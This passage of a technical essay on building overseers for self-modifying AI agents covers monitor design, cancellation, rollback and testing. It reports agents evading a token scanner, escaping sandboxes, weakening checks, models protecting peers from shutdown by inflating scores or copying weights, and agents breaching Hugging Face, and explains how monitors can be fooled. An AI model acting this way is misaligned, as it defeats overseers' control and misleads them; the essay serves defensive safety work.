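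They also consider agents that work on L3M's own code. A change that breaks a proved property will not compile, but an agent could weaken the statement of the property until its change does compile. Version 114 used the same trick in a different setting. Their answer is to keep the specification and the evaluation criteria under a separate grant that the optimising agent does not hold. L3M has a similar rule for build scripts. An agent may edit one, but a person has to approve it. The approval is tied to a fingerprint of the exact text, so any later edit cancels the approval. A builder could handle an agent's proposed changes to an overseer's prompt in the same way.

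Confinement makes the agent less capable. Eisenach and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with three attempts at each task. With a shell and no review, L3M solved 41.7% of the tasks at least once. With only tools whose effects it could undo or whose tokens limited their reach, it solved 27.0%. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, solved 59.5% with its permission checks off. The gap between Claude Code and the confined L3M probably overstates the effect of confinement, since nobody had tuned L3M's prompts and tools. The drop from 41.7% to 27.0% is a fairer estimate because only the tools differed, though 37 tasks are too few for a precise measurement.

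### What a protected overseer can still get wrong

Isolation ensures that an overseer runs its builder's code on records the agent has not altered, but it does not make the overseer's verdicts correct. Eisenach and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their proofs, which cover what a tool call can do but not whether the model should have made it.

The agent still writes much of what the overseer reads. A protected overseer would receive, word for word, the comment that presented version 114's change as a new format, or a claim that removing a sandbox improves efficiency. An agent can also make an accurate record harder to interpret. If it puts twenty steps into one program, the log contains the program's text and result but no reasoning between the steps. L3M encourages this because it saves model calls, and an agent might do it for that reason alone.

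L3M's review of shell commands gives some idea of how much an agent's own account can influence a reviewer. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in these tests, reads the proposed command and the agent's reason for it. If it objects, the agent can defend the command, switch to another tool or withdraw. The reviewer approved about two thirds of commands at first. When it objected and the agent defended the command, it changed its verdict to safe about nine times in ten. Many of the objections may have been mistaken, since most shell commands in a benchmark are harmless. But the reviewer could also be giving way too easily, and someone would have to check the commands independently to distinguish these explanations.

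## Designing the overseer model

Robeyns and colleagues publish SICA's overseer prompt and an example verdict, so a builder can see how the design works and what it leaves out.

At each check, SICA's program fills a template with the current trace, the overseer's notes from earlier checks, the time of the last check and the current time. The trace is a shortened text tree of agents, messages and tool calls. The overseer needs the notes because each check is a new model call without access to the previous ones. The two times help it distinguish a stalled agent from one that has just started.

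Robeyns and colleagues ask the overseer to notice when agents stray from their task, but the template has no slot for the task, and neither of their printed traces includes the problem statement. An overseer reading those traces would have to infer the task from excerpts of the agents' messages. A builder should give the overseer the task word for word, along with any limits the user has set.

The overseer answers by filling in a form. In the printed example, a software developer sub-agent keeps trying to install a program.

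| Field | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Making progress? | No |
| Looping? | Yes |
| Agent now running | The software developer |
| Reasons for sending a message | It ignored an earlier warning, so it is time to cancel |
| Message needed? | Yes |
| Agent to notify | The parent |
| Message | The developer was looping; consider starting another with clearer instructions |
| Cancel an agent? | Yes |
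| Agent to cancel | The software developer |
| Next check | By time, after 10 (presumably seconds) |
| Notes for the next check | Watch how the parent handles the cancellation |

The order of the form's fields is a weakness because a language model writes from start to finish. Unless it has reasoned beforehand, it decides whether the agent is looping before it has written any reasons. Moving the reasons to the top would have no drawback. The form also has no field for explaining a cancellation, and in the example the overseer puts the explanation in the field about messages.

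The overseer's possible responses form a ladder:

1. It notifies the agent. The message appears in the agent's context, where the model reads it before continuing. If an agent seems stuck after finishing its work, the message reminds it how to end its run.
2. It cancels the agent, but only after at least one warning.
3. It tells the parent agent why, so that the parent can change its plan.
4. If repeated attempts fail and the task looks hopeless, it asks the main agent to exit early.

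Only the cancellation works without the agents' cooperation. The early exit is a request, which the main agent has to carry out by calling a tool.

Robeyns and colleagues wrote the prompt mainly to catch agents that are stuck or off course. The overseer may cancel an agent that makes no progress, wastes resources or clearly departs from its instructions, but should "use cancellations sparingly". They advise this because a replacement sub-agent often has to start from scratch. None of the listed considerations covers stolen credentials, sandbox escapes or copied benchmark answers, and an agent that cheated quickly would appear to be making excellent progress.

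One rule requires the overseer to step in immediately if an agent working on its own code tests a new tool by calling it through the program that is already running. The overseer must tell the agent to launch a new agent or write a test script instead. The running program presumably still contains the old code, so the test would be worthless. This rule prevents wasted effort, but a safety rule could have the same structure. Robeyns and colleagues note that a builder can prompt the overseer to cancel agents for other kinds of behaviour.

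### Turning an efficiency rule into a safety rule

One of SICA's own benchmarks is a good test case. The agent receives a code repository at one commit (a saved version) and must edit a file to match the next commit. It could earn full marks by finding the later commit and copying the file. A builder can delete later commits from the agent's copy, but the agent might still download the public repository, and downloading software is often a normal part of its work.

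Under SICA's current rule, the overseer could treat this only as a departure from instructions, and would have to warn the agent first. A safety rule might read:

The overseer should cancel an agent at once, without messaging it first, if the agent has obtained or tried to obtain the later version of a file that its task asks it to reproduce. The overseer should give the number of the tool call and copy the part of the command or result that shows this. The agent's own description of the command is not enough evidence. If the entry for that call is shortened, the overseer should request the full text before deciding.

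This rule specifies the forbidden act, so the overseer no longer has to judge how far an agent may deviate. It also covers failed attempts, which may not be visible in the final answer.

Requiring the overseer to cite a tool call and copy text from it makes its verdict easier to check. Before the cancellation goes ahead, ordinary code can confirm that the call exists and contains the copied text, which guards against invented evidence. SICA's form would need new fields for this evidence. The overseer would also need a way to request full trace entries, because the shortened trace rarely shows a whole command.

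The largest change is dropping the warning. A warning can help an agent that is stuck in a loop, but it shows a cheating agent which method the overseer noticed, so the agent can try another. The message to the parent also needs to change. After a failed installation, it makes sense to advise the parent to start another developer with clearer instructions. But if the parent suggested the shortcut, it may suggest it to the next developer too, so the overseer should check the parent's instructions and cancel the parent as well if necessary.

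A mistaken cancellation destroys a good run and gives the agent no chance to correct course. Builders should therefore reserve immediate cancellation for serious acts that leave clear evidence in the log.

### Single actions and whole sequences

Some harmful acts are hard to recognise one step at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes problems that staff found while using an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions from the server behind an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt when it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when its program ran, which hid the whole token from the scanner. An overseer that judged each action separately might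 have found nothing wrong with either piece.

Another case shows why the overseer needs the user's instructions. OpenAI's staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request (a proposed code change) on the public site GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then opened the pull request. Coding agents routinely open pull requests, and this one was wrong only because the model disobeyed the user's limit and bypassed the sandbox to do it. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, which is a good reason to repeat them to the overseer at every check.

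OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that reads the whole run so far. If the monitor suspects that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because OpenAI gives no counts and tested the monitor on kinds of failure OpenAI already knew about.

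One of the "minor" misses was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It did no damage only because it timed out. The overseer's rules should cover what the agent attempted, because an overseer that judges by outcomes would treat a command like this as harmless. In SICA, where the overseer runs inside the agent's program, the same command would presumably have killed the overseer too.

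Checking single actions is still useful because it takes little compute and can block a plainly forbidden command before it runs. Reading the whole sequence takes more compute and can exceed the model's context window. SICA's overseer does look at the sequence, but the entries it sees are shortened and could easily omit both halves of a split token. The overseer's notes could help if the builder instructed it to record suspicious fragments, such as an unexplained string that the agent stored in a file, and to look for later uses of them.

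### Choosing the model and what it reads

Robeyns and colleagues allow SICA's overseer to use a different model from the agent. Using the same model is simpler, and the builder has to trust only one provider with the traces. But a copy of the agent's model is likely to share its mistakes, and may accept the reasoning that misled the agent. A different model helps to the extent that its mistakes differ from the agent's, and the builder has to measure how much they do.

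A stronger model can follow more complicated code and is more likely to see where a long series of actions is heading. It also costs more, and the title of The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* indicates that the cost can be large. A weaker model can read more of the trace for the same money. For simple questions, such as whether an agent opened a certain folder, ordinary code is cheaper still and more reliable.

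The builder must also decide whether the overseer should read the agent's reasoning or only its actions. In the split-token case, the model wrote in both its reasoning and its comments to the user that it was getting around the scanner. An overseer that read this would have known the purpose of the fragments without reconstructing it from the code. But text in the trace can also mislead the overseer, whether the agent wrote it or retrieved it from elsewhere. An overseer that sees only actions is harder to mislead this way, but it has to infer their purpose.

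A builder can combine action-only review with review of the agent's reasoning by having the overseer assess the actions first and then showing it the reasoning. The overseer could flag more behavior as suspicious after seeing the reasoning, but only a person could use the reasoning to dismiss a flag.

Several overseers can divide the work. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company was strengthening its monitoring at every stage of training. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the new system combines activation classifiers with multi-stage automated investigators. An activation classifier looks for patterns in the numbers a model computes as it writes. Someone who rents a commercial model usually cannot see those numbers, but can still have a cheap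 overseer read everything and pass whatever it flags to a stronger one, although problems the first overseer misses will never reach the second.

Separate overseers also make sense for separate jobs. Under SICA's existing prompt, the overseer should be patient with struggling agents, but under the safety rule above, it should cancel immediately. One model with both instructions might be patient when it should cancel. Running three copies of the same model with the same prompt would help much less, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

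### Reluctance to shut down another model

An overseer is useless if it recognises a violation but reports that there was none. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight models and found that all of them sometimes protected another model from shutdown without being instructed to, which the researchers call peer preservation.

*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes tests set in a fictional company, where the tested model either evaluated another agent or managed the server that held that agent's weights. If the tested model did its job faithfully, the other agent would be shut down. The tested model also learned how well the two had worked together.

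*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, describes the six scenarios. In one, the tested model scores 20 answers that the researchers designed to fall below the pass mark. Another adds a configuration file that the model can edit to disable the shutdown. In a third, a server is about to shut down and the model is allowed to rescue only files updated in 2025 or later. The other agent's weights date from 2024, so the model should leave them behind.

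Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of an agent with a good record in 99.7% of trials, and that Gemini 3 Pro copied another agent's weights to a different server in up to 97%. These figures are among the highest in the study and are a poor guide to the average. Claude Haiku 4.5 more often refused the task openly, and wrote that the other agent deserved an appeal first. An open refusal is much easier for a builder to handle than an inflated score, because a program can detect a missing verdict and pause the run.

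In a second experiment in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, Yang tested four models. Some overrode the shutdown, some refused and some complied fully, so the choice of overseer model matters. Yang's largest reported effects concern a model's own shutdown. GPT-4o's self-preservation rate rose from 1% to 43% when its context mentioned another model.

The replication confirmed the direction of Potter and colleagues' results for most scenarios, but not their size. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When the original team reran Gemini 3 Flash with the same set-up, it could not reproduce its own numbers. The replicators suspect a change behind Google's API. A commercial model's behaviour can evidently change while its name stays the same, so builders should retest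 an overseer regularly, even if they have changed nothing.

Designers should also test the overseer with the settings they will use. More reasoning effort raised the rate of peer preservation in Gemini 3 Flash but lowered it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models tended to show more peer preservation, though the trend did not hold between every pair of sizes. The smallest model often failed to look up its record with the other agent, and looked it up reliably only after the researchers added a reminder. A model that skips steps in its instructions would be a poor overseer even if it were neutral.

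The replicators also replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the agent. This counts against the idea that AI systems are loyal to one another, and suggests that they are lenient towards anyone a verdict would harm. If so, buying the overseer from a different company would not remove the problem.

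Critics question what the experiments measure. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports the objection that the models may have recognised an artificial test. Others find the talk of protection too human, or point out that models trained on human writing would be expected to imitate human protectiveness. Potter replied that the name describes an outcome, not a motive, which answers the complaint about human language but not the one about artificial tests. Kahn reports that the researchers also found Gemini 3.1 Pro frequently copying weights in two agent programs that companies use. This makes the set-up more realistic, although the task was still invented.

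Unclear instructions may explain part of the behaviour. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined models that resisted their own shutdown and found that they stopped resisting once the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority. That result may not carry over to the shutdown of another model, but a sentence in the overseer's prompt that gives safety rules priority over finishing the task is easy enough to include anyway.

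SICA's overseer makes a less consequential decision than the models in these experiments, because cancelling an agent ends one run without deleting any weights, and the parent can start a replacement. But SICA's instruction to cancel sparingly would make any bias toward protecting agents hard to detect, since a lenient overseer would appear to be following that instruction.

A builder can reduce the risk by leaving past collaboration out of the overseer's context and separating its judgement from the consequences. The overseer would report whether the forbidden act occurred and which event shows it, and ordinary code would cancel the run if it did. The safety rule above would begin with "Report" instead of "Cancel". The separation seems likely to help, because the models in the experiments had information that a low score meant shutdown, but a builder would have to test it.

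### When a person decides

SICA's verdict form has no option for referring a decision to a person. The agent continues unless the overseer cancels it, so the overseer must choose between sending a message and cancelling even when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI's monitor for long runs can also pause the agent, so a false alarm delays the work without destroying it.

A system that pauses an agent for human review needs a default action in case nobody responds. According to eWeek, OpenAI halts a flagged process unless staff confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. For a self-modifying agent that runs overnight, halting by default is safer than resuming automatically, because an unanswered alert would otherwise have no effect.

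In an improvement loop, someone with no stake in the score should decide how to respond to serious alerts, because cancelling a run can lower the score of a promising version. OpenAI's monitor for long runs instead alerts the user, who knows what the task requires but also wants it finished. The person deciding should see the original tool calls as well as the overseer's summary, since the summary could contain the mistake they are supposed to catch.

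People can make such decisions carefully only if there are few of them. OpenAI deliberately made its first safeguards conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less often. In an experiment the size of SICA's, with more than 1,600 benchmark runs, an overseer that paused 5% of runs would produce over 80 alerts. A small team could review that many over several days, but if each paused run had to wait for an answer, the delays could last longer than the experiment.

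## When the overseer acts and what cancelling an agent stops

SICA's overseer is asynchronous: it runs beside the agent, and the agent does not wait for its verdict. It can therefore respond to a forbidden act only after the agent has committed it. Suppose an agent breaks a rule just after a check, and the overseer takes five seconds to answer (a figure chosen only for illustration). Because SICA's prompt requires a warning before any cancellation, events would run as follows:

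1. At 30 seconds, the next check begins, and the overseer sees the act in the trace.
2. At 35 seconds, it sends a warning.
3. At 65 seconds, another check shows that the agent has carried on.
4. At 70 seconds, the overseer cancels the agent.

The delay can thus reach 60 seconds plus two overseer responses, even if the overseer recognises the act the first time it sees it. The overseer can shorten the delay by asking for an earlier check. In the example verdict that Robeyns and colleagues print, it asks for the next check after 10 seconds, which would cut the total to 50 seconds. A rule that allowed immediate cancellation would cut it to 35 seconds. SICA also runs checks on "key events", but Robeyns and colleagues do not list them. If every shell command counted as one, most of the first 30-second wait would be avoided.

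In SICA's second printed trace, one software developer sub-agent made 21 tool calls in 331 seconds, or one every 16 seconds. At that rate, it could make about four more calls in the minute before cancellation. It could do more than that number suggests, because a single call can run a whole program. The trace prints durations for 28 tool calls, and 23 of them round to 0.0 seconds. Only one, a command that failed after 120.3 seconds, ran long enough that a check every 30 seconds would be certain to catch it running.

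Long commands cause a different problem, because the agent's model cannot read a warning while the agent waits for a command to finish. The overseer could warn the agent at 35 seconds and cancel it at 70, before the model has seen the warning. To give the agent a chance to respond, a builder should start the countdown to cancellation only when the agent next calls its model.

Many of SICA's benchmark runs end before the overseer could cancel them. The last version averaged 114.5 seconds per problem. After an act at a random moment, the next check is 15 seconds away on average, so with five-second responses the typical delay before cancellation is 55 seconds, nearly half of an average run. An agent that cheats in the second half will usually have submitted its answer by then. The builder can still throw out the score, but the overseer will not have stopped the cheating.

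### Making the agent wait

A synchronous check has to pass before the agent's next action takes effect, so the agent is idle during every check. In a collection of experimental coding agents, Monperrus describes one that pauses for two seconds before each shell command so that a person or a supervising model can cancel the command. He estimates that a small model needs about that long to classify a command as safe or dangerous.

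That figure allows a rough estimate of how much waiting would have slowed SICA. The improvement step in the second trace took 617.5 seconds and included 38 tool calls. The trace lists 28 of them, including 8 shell commands. If the other ten had the same mix, the step ran about 11 shell commands.

| Method | Time added to the step | What can happen before a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer every 30 seconds | None | A minute or more of further work |
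| Small model checks every tool call (2 seconds each) | 76 seconds (12%) | No tool call |
| Stronger model checks every tool call (10 seconds each, assumed) | 380 seconds (62%) | No tool call |
| Small model checks shell commands only | About 22 seconds (4%) | Anything the agent does with other tools |
| Two-second pause before shell commands | About 22 seconds (4%) | The command itself, if the verdict takes over two seconds |

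The pause and the synchronous check on shell commands add the same delay here, but only the check keeps blocking a command if the overseer crashes or takes three seconds to answer. With the pause, the command runs once the two seconds are up. Two seconds is also too short for a person to understand anything but a simple command.

Checking only risky actions takes little compute, but someone has to define "risky". Another agent that Monperrus describes must label each shell command with a type, such as collecting information or changing state, and give a reason. A call without both never reaches the shell. The labels make a trace easier to follow, but a builder should not use them to decide which commands to check, because an agent could label a deletion as information gathering. The tool's name isn't enough either, because an agent can write a harmful script with its editing tool and then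 run it with an innocent-looking command. A check on shell commands therefore has to cover the files they run.

Waiting for checks also changes what SICA's utility formula rewards. The first printed trace contains 12 tool calls, so a two-second check on each would add 24 seconds and lower the run's utility by 0.02. This loss is about ten times what the agent might gain by deleting its present overseer. An agent could recover some of it by combining several steps into one call. A builder can remove this incentive by stopping the benchmark clock during each check.

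An overseer could in principle read continuously instead of at intervals. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which several instances of a model run at once and read one another's text as it appears. The framework was tried on system monitoring, among other tasks, with existing Qwen models and no extra training. An overseer in this framework could read the agent's reasoning as the agent wrote it and object before the tool call that followed. However, the instances read one another quickly because they share the model's internal memory, so the agent and overseer would have to be copies of the same model, with the same blind spots. And unless the agent had to wait for the overseer, an objection could still come too late to stop the call.

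For most builders, the sensible arrangement is probably to check the few kinds of irreversible actions synchronously and have an asynchronous overseer read the whole run.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting a run

Computer scientists studied the limits of such monitors long before language models. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a run and halt it. A run here is a sequence of actions a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, possibly without end. A property classifies each run as acceptable or unacceptable based on that run alone.

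A safety property requires that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so after a finite number of actions, and nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. "The agent never opens the answer file" is a safety property. So is "the agent sends nothing over the network after it has read a password", although to check this one the monitor has to keep track of whether the agent has read a password.

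A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "the agent eventually submits an answer" or "every sub-agent eventually reports to its parent". However badly a run has gone so far, it could still go on to satisfy the property. Bowen Alpern and Schneider showed in 1985 that every property of single runs combines a safety property and a liveness property.

A monitor that can only halt runs can enforce only safety properties. For any other property, by definition, there is at least one unacceptable run in which, after each action, some continuation would still make the run acceptable. If the monitor halts this run at any point, it may cut off a run that would have turned out well, but if it never halts the run, it allows the unacceptable one.

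This matters for SICA because its overseer mainly looks for agents that are stuck, and progress is a liveness property. Cancelling an agent cannot make it finish its task. The overseer can send advice, or end a run that seems hopeless so that the parent may try again, but both actions rely on a guess about what the agent would have done next. A deadline is a borderline case. "The agent submits an answer within 300 seconds" is a safety property, because any violation is certain once 300 seconds have passed. But halting the agent does not enforce it, because a halted agent cannot submit an answer.

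Even for a safety property, halting works only if the monitor can recognise a violation from what it has seen so far and sees each action before it takes effect. Schneider's monitors follow exact rules, whereas an overseer model makes a judgement and sometimes misses violations. If the monitor learns only afterwards that the agent has opened the answer file, halting the run cannot make it acceptable.

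An asynchronous overseer can still enforce a weaker property, such as "the agent does nothing more than 70 seconds after its first forbidden act", if it recognises the act at the first check and cancellation takes effect immediately. The value of this property depends on the harm. If an agent is copying a million customer records at a thousand a second, cancelling it after 70 seconds protects 93% of them, but cancelling it can't undo a single command that deletes the database.

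Some harmful acts need preparation, which gives a slow overseer more time. If an agent must first collect credentials and then find a server to use them on, the builder can forbid collecting credentials. The overseer then has until the agent reaches the server to cancel it, and may well be fast enough. But it will also cancel some agents that had a harmless reason to collect credentials.

A monitor cannot check other requirements from a single run because they concern more than one. For example, "The agent behaves the same whether or not anyone is watching" compares watched runs with unwatched ones. Schneider makes the same point about rules on information flow, which concern whether a secret influenced what a program did. Checking them requires knowing what the program would have done with a different secret.

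Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker, in *Edit Automata* (2005), considered more powerful monitors, which can also suppress or insert actions. These monitors can enforce some properties that are not safety properties, by holding actions back until they clearly belong to an acceptable sequence. Suppose a builder wants a test to follow every change to a tool. A monitor that halts the agent right after a change leaves the untested change in place. A stronger monitor can keep the change in a separate copy, let the test run there, and put the change into effect only together with the test's result.

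This suits self-modifying agents, since most of what they produce is code that can wait. But some actions can't be delayed, such as a web request whose reply the agent needs before it can continue. The monitor has to either send that request or refuse it.

### How far a cancellation reaches

All of this assumes that an agent stops when it is cancelled. In many agent programs, cancelling sets a flag that the agent's main loop checks from time to time. According to the documentation of selectools, a small open-source library for building agents, its loop checks the flag before each model call and after each tool call, so a cancellation can take as long as one model call plus one tool call. If SICA worked this way, the command that ran for 120.3 seconds could have delayed a cancellation by two minutes. Robeyns and colleagues do not say what SICA does with a command that is already running.

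Text generation is the easiest thing to stop. The scaffold closes its connection to the model and carries out no more tool calls. The provider may generate and charge for a little more text, but that text has no effect because the scaffold no longer acts on it.

Programs that the agent has started are harder to stop, because they may keep running after the agent's own process ends. One of the agents that Monperrus describes starts shell commands in the background without waiting for them to finish, so several may be running when a cancellation arrives. Even an ordinary agent can start a program that detaches itself and keeps running. Shutting down the whole container from outside ends every program in it, including any that nobody kept track of. In SICA this would also end the overseer, which is another reason to run the overseer outside the container.

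Cancelling an agent may not stop its task, because the parent agent may start a replacement with the same goal. After an attempted theft, the overseer should cancel the whole tree of agents.

Shutting down the container does not stop jobs that the agent has handed to other machines. It may have scheduled a program for midnight, or asked a company's build server to run some code. The builder has to find each of these jobs in the trace and cancel it through the service that holds it. Cancelling the agent also does not recall messages it has already sent or files it has published. Any password it has copied keeps working until someone changes it.

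The most important things a cancelled self-modifying agent leaves behind may be its own notes, stored procedures and code, which later runs will load. If SICA's overseer cancels an improvement step partway through, the new version may contain an incomplete change. SICA's published algorithm has no step for discarding such a version, so the loop would presumably test it like any other, and it could score well if it still runs. It is safer to have agents edit a temporary copy and to delete that copy after any cancellation.

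### Stopping and undoing

Cancelling an agent prevents its future actions, but reversing past ones requires rollback, which restores a state the system saved earlier. Wei and colleagues point out that rollback covers only effects within its "recovery model", meaning what the system has saved and can restore.

Restoring SICA's code is simple because the loop keeps a complete copy of every version. However, Robeyns and colleagues report that failed versions stay in the archive. These are meant to serve as examples of what not to do, but early ideas strongly influenced later ones, and a poor early idea, such as a fixation on caching open files, often led to more poor ideas. A builder might reject version 9 because its notes recommend a forbidden shortcut, and go back to version 8. Unless the builder also removes version 9 from the archive, version 8 can read about the shortcut when it next looks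 for an improvement.

Wei and colleagues therefore want recovery to cover the agent's code and any skills, memories and caches it derived from the faulty version. When several teams share a library of skills, someone must also find out who used the faulty version, withdraw it, repair the work that depended on it and investigate anything it did without authorisation. This is practical only if the log records which version produced each file and which agents read that file. Before deleting anything, the builder should save a copy that no agent can read, since it may be the only evidence of what went wrong.

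Effects outside the recovery model need compensation instead. A builder can refund a payment or ask a recipient to delete a file, but cannot make the recipient forget it. Wei and colleagues give the example of software that decides which patients to treat first, where restoring the old version does not bring back a missed chance of treatment. They recommend authorising such actions in advance and limiting spending or physical force, because no later step can make up for a wrong decision.

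### The Hugging Face incident as a test of delay

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks left their isolated test environment and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident shows how long it can take to notice and stop agents at a company with plenty of monitoring tools, but it is not evidence about self-modification, because the agents were not rewriting themselves. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and from a summary of Hugging Face's timeline in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

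| Date | What people noticed | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission | Nothing reported |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | Nothing; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | The service; cybersecurity evaluations resumed on July 7 |
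| July 11–13 | Hugging Face detected intruders in its production systems | The intruders' access, on July 13 |
| July 19–20 | Another security alert led OpenAI to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | The evaluation |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI looked for other uses of the models involved | All work with the main model, its relatives and its derivatives |

Wei and colleagues suggest judging defences partly by how long they take to isolate a problem. OpenAI took 22 days from the alert of June 27 to begin stopping the evaluation. Only a small part of that was the kind of detection time that matters for SICA's overseer. The tool had raised an alert and the staff had found its source, but they did not think it serious enough to stop the run, so checking every second would not have helped them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises the same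 missed opportunity.

OpenAI's response also played no part in ending the attack on Hugging Face. Its alert of July 19 came six days after Hugging Face had cut off access, and concerned activity in OpenAI's own systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face credits its own AI with much of the detection. SecurityBrief UK reports that a language model there separates important signals from routine activity in security records, and that combining these signals exposed the break-in. The records came from Hugging Face's systems, so they did not depend on what the agents reported about themselves. The agents were still in the production systems for about two days.

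OpenAI had traces of the agents' reasoning and actions. When it later searched them in detail, it found that some agents had written at the time that the attack was probably unauthorised. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its chain-of-thought monitors did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote, but the evidence is weakened by changes OpenAI made during its investigation. It improved the monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour that had occurred, so it may then have tested the monitor on the same behaviour. An alert would also have helped only if staff had responded differently from how they did on June 27.

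METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that study AI risks, published their own analysis of these events, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. Evidence about the decision of June 27 and the response after July 19 therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

The incident also shows how much can remain after agents are stopped. On July 5 and over the following days, OpenAI shut down the shared service, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' messages. By July 8, a day after the evaluations resumed, agents were exchanging messages there again. OpenAI notes that it had trained their model during the weeks when the earlier message board existed. Rebuilding the service did not change the model's weights, so it could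 not remove anything the model had learned from this. On July 19, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. To clean up, OpenAI's staff had to end the runs, remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

OpenAI now gives its staff 30 minutes to dismiss a serious alert, and agents can do a lot in that time. Hugging Face's daily totals add up to 17,613 actions between July 9 and July 13, or roughly three a minute. At the average rate, the agents would have carried out about 80 more actions in half an hour, and more at busy times. A builder can avoid this by having the system pause the run as soon as a serious alert arrives and letting staff restart it if the alert proves false. OpenAI says it is working towards fully automatic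 shutdown for severe cases.

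## Testing the overseer and interpreting its error rates

Robeyns and colleagues do not report how often SICA's overseer caught a stuck agent or how often it interrupted a healthy one. They also report no run without the overseer, so it is unclear whether the loop would have done just as well on its own. Anyone who wants to rely on such an overseer for safety has to measure its performance separately from testing each modified agent.

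### A test with known answers

A basic test has five steps:

1. Write down the acts that the overseer should catch, such as obtaining the later version of a file that the agent has to reproduce, and decide in advance how to treat borderline cases.
2. Collect traces with and without these acts, and mark the event at which each act begins.
3. Use some of the traces to improve the overseer's prompt and hold the rest back. Keep all traces of the same task together, so that the held-back set contains only new tasks.
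4. Once the prompt is final, replay each held-back trace in stages, showing the overseer only what it would have seen after 30 seconds, 60 seconds and so on.
5. Count the missed acts and the false alarms, and measure the time from each act to the first alarm.

A recorded trace has to be replayed to the overseer in stages because the finished trace shows how the run ended, which a live overseer could not know. The time to detection is only part of the delay before an agent stops. A replay also can't show how an agent would have responded to a warning, so the builder needs a few live trials.

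Builders rarely have enough real violations to test an overseer, so they have to plant some. Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) give a good example in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*. They made 637 pairs of cases from personal-assistant tasks. Each pair had one case with an injected fault, such as a fabricated claim or a shortcut aimed at the evaluation, and a clean control from the same episode. They score a monitor by subtracting its false-alarm rate on the controls from its detection rate on the faulty cases, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Their verifier, Sauron, flagged 97% of the faulty cases and 2% of the controls. But Sauron grades finished runs and can inspect the data they left behind, so a live overseer would probably do worse. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than those an agent commits in pursuit of a score.

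Matched controls are important because bad runs often differ from good ones in ways unrelated to the fault. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 had failed. Step count alone ranked a random failed run above a random successful one about 72% of the time. On data like these, a monitor could look competent just by flagging long runs.

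Overall accuracy can also mislead. When Naagarajan and Streif asked a Mistral model whether each run had succeeded, it called 99% of them failures. Answering "failure" every time would have been right for 90% of these runs without helping a builder tell successes from failures, so a test should report misses and false alarms separately.

Labelling takes time even for experts. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three specialists studied 184 failures to find the earliest mistake whose correction would have saved each run. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and the specialists were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Some failures may have no such step. Naagarajan and Streif replayed their failed runs and could confirm a step that put the goal out of reach in only 11% of them. In most of the others, the agent had given up.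 A forbidden act is easier to label because it corresponds to a particular event in the log, whether or not the run would otherwise have succeeded.

The builder should also run the same tasks with the overseer switched off to learn whether it helps. SICA's 50 SWE-bench tasks would be too few to reveal a modest effect.

### How well models find faults in agent traces

Language models were bad at locating errors in agent traces in 2025. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 traces, some from agents researching questions in the GAIA benchmark and others from a coding agent working on SWE-bench. The best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces for identifying both the location and type of an error. Scores fell as traces grew longer, and the SWE-bench traces were too long for the context windows of three of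 the eight models. On Who&When, the dataset Zhang, Yin and colleagues built from 184 failures, the best methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step 14.2% of the time.

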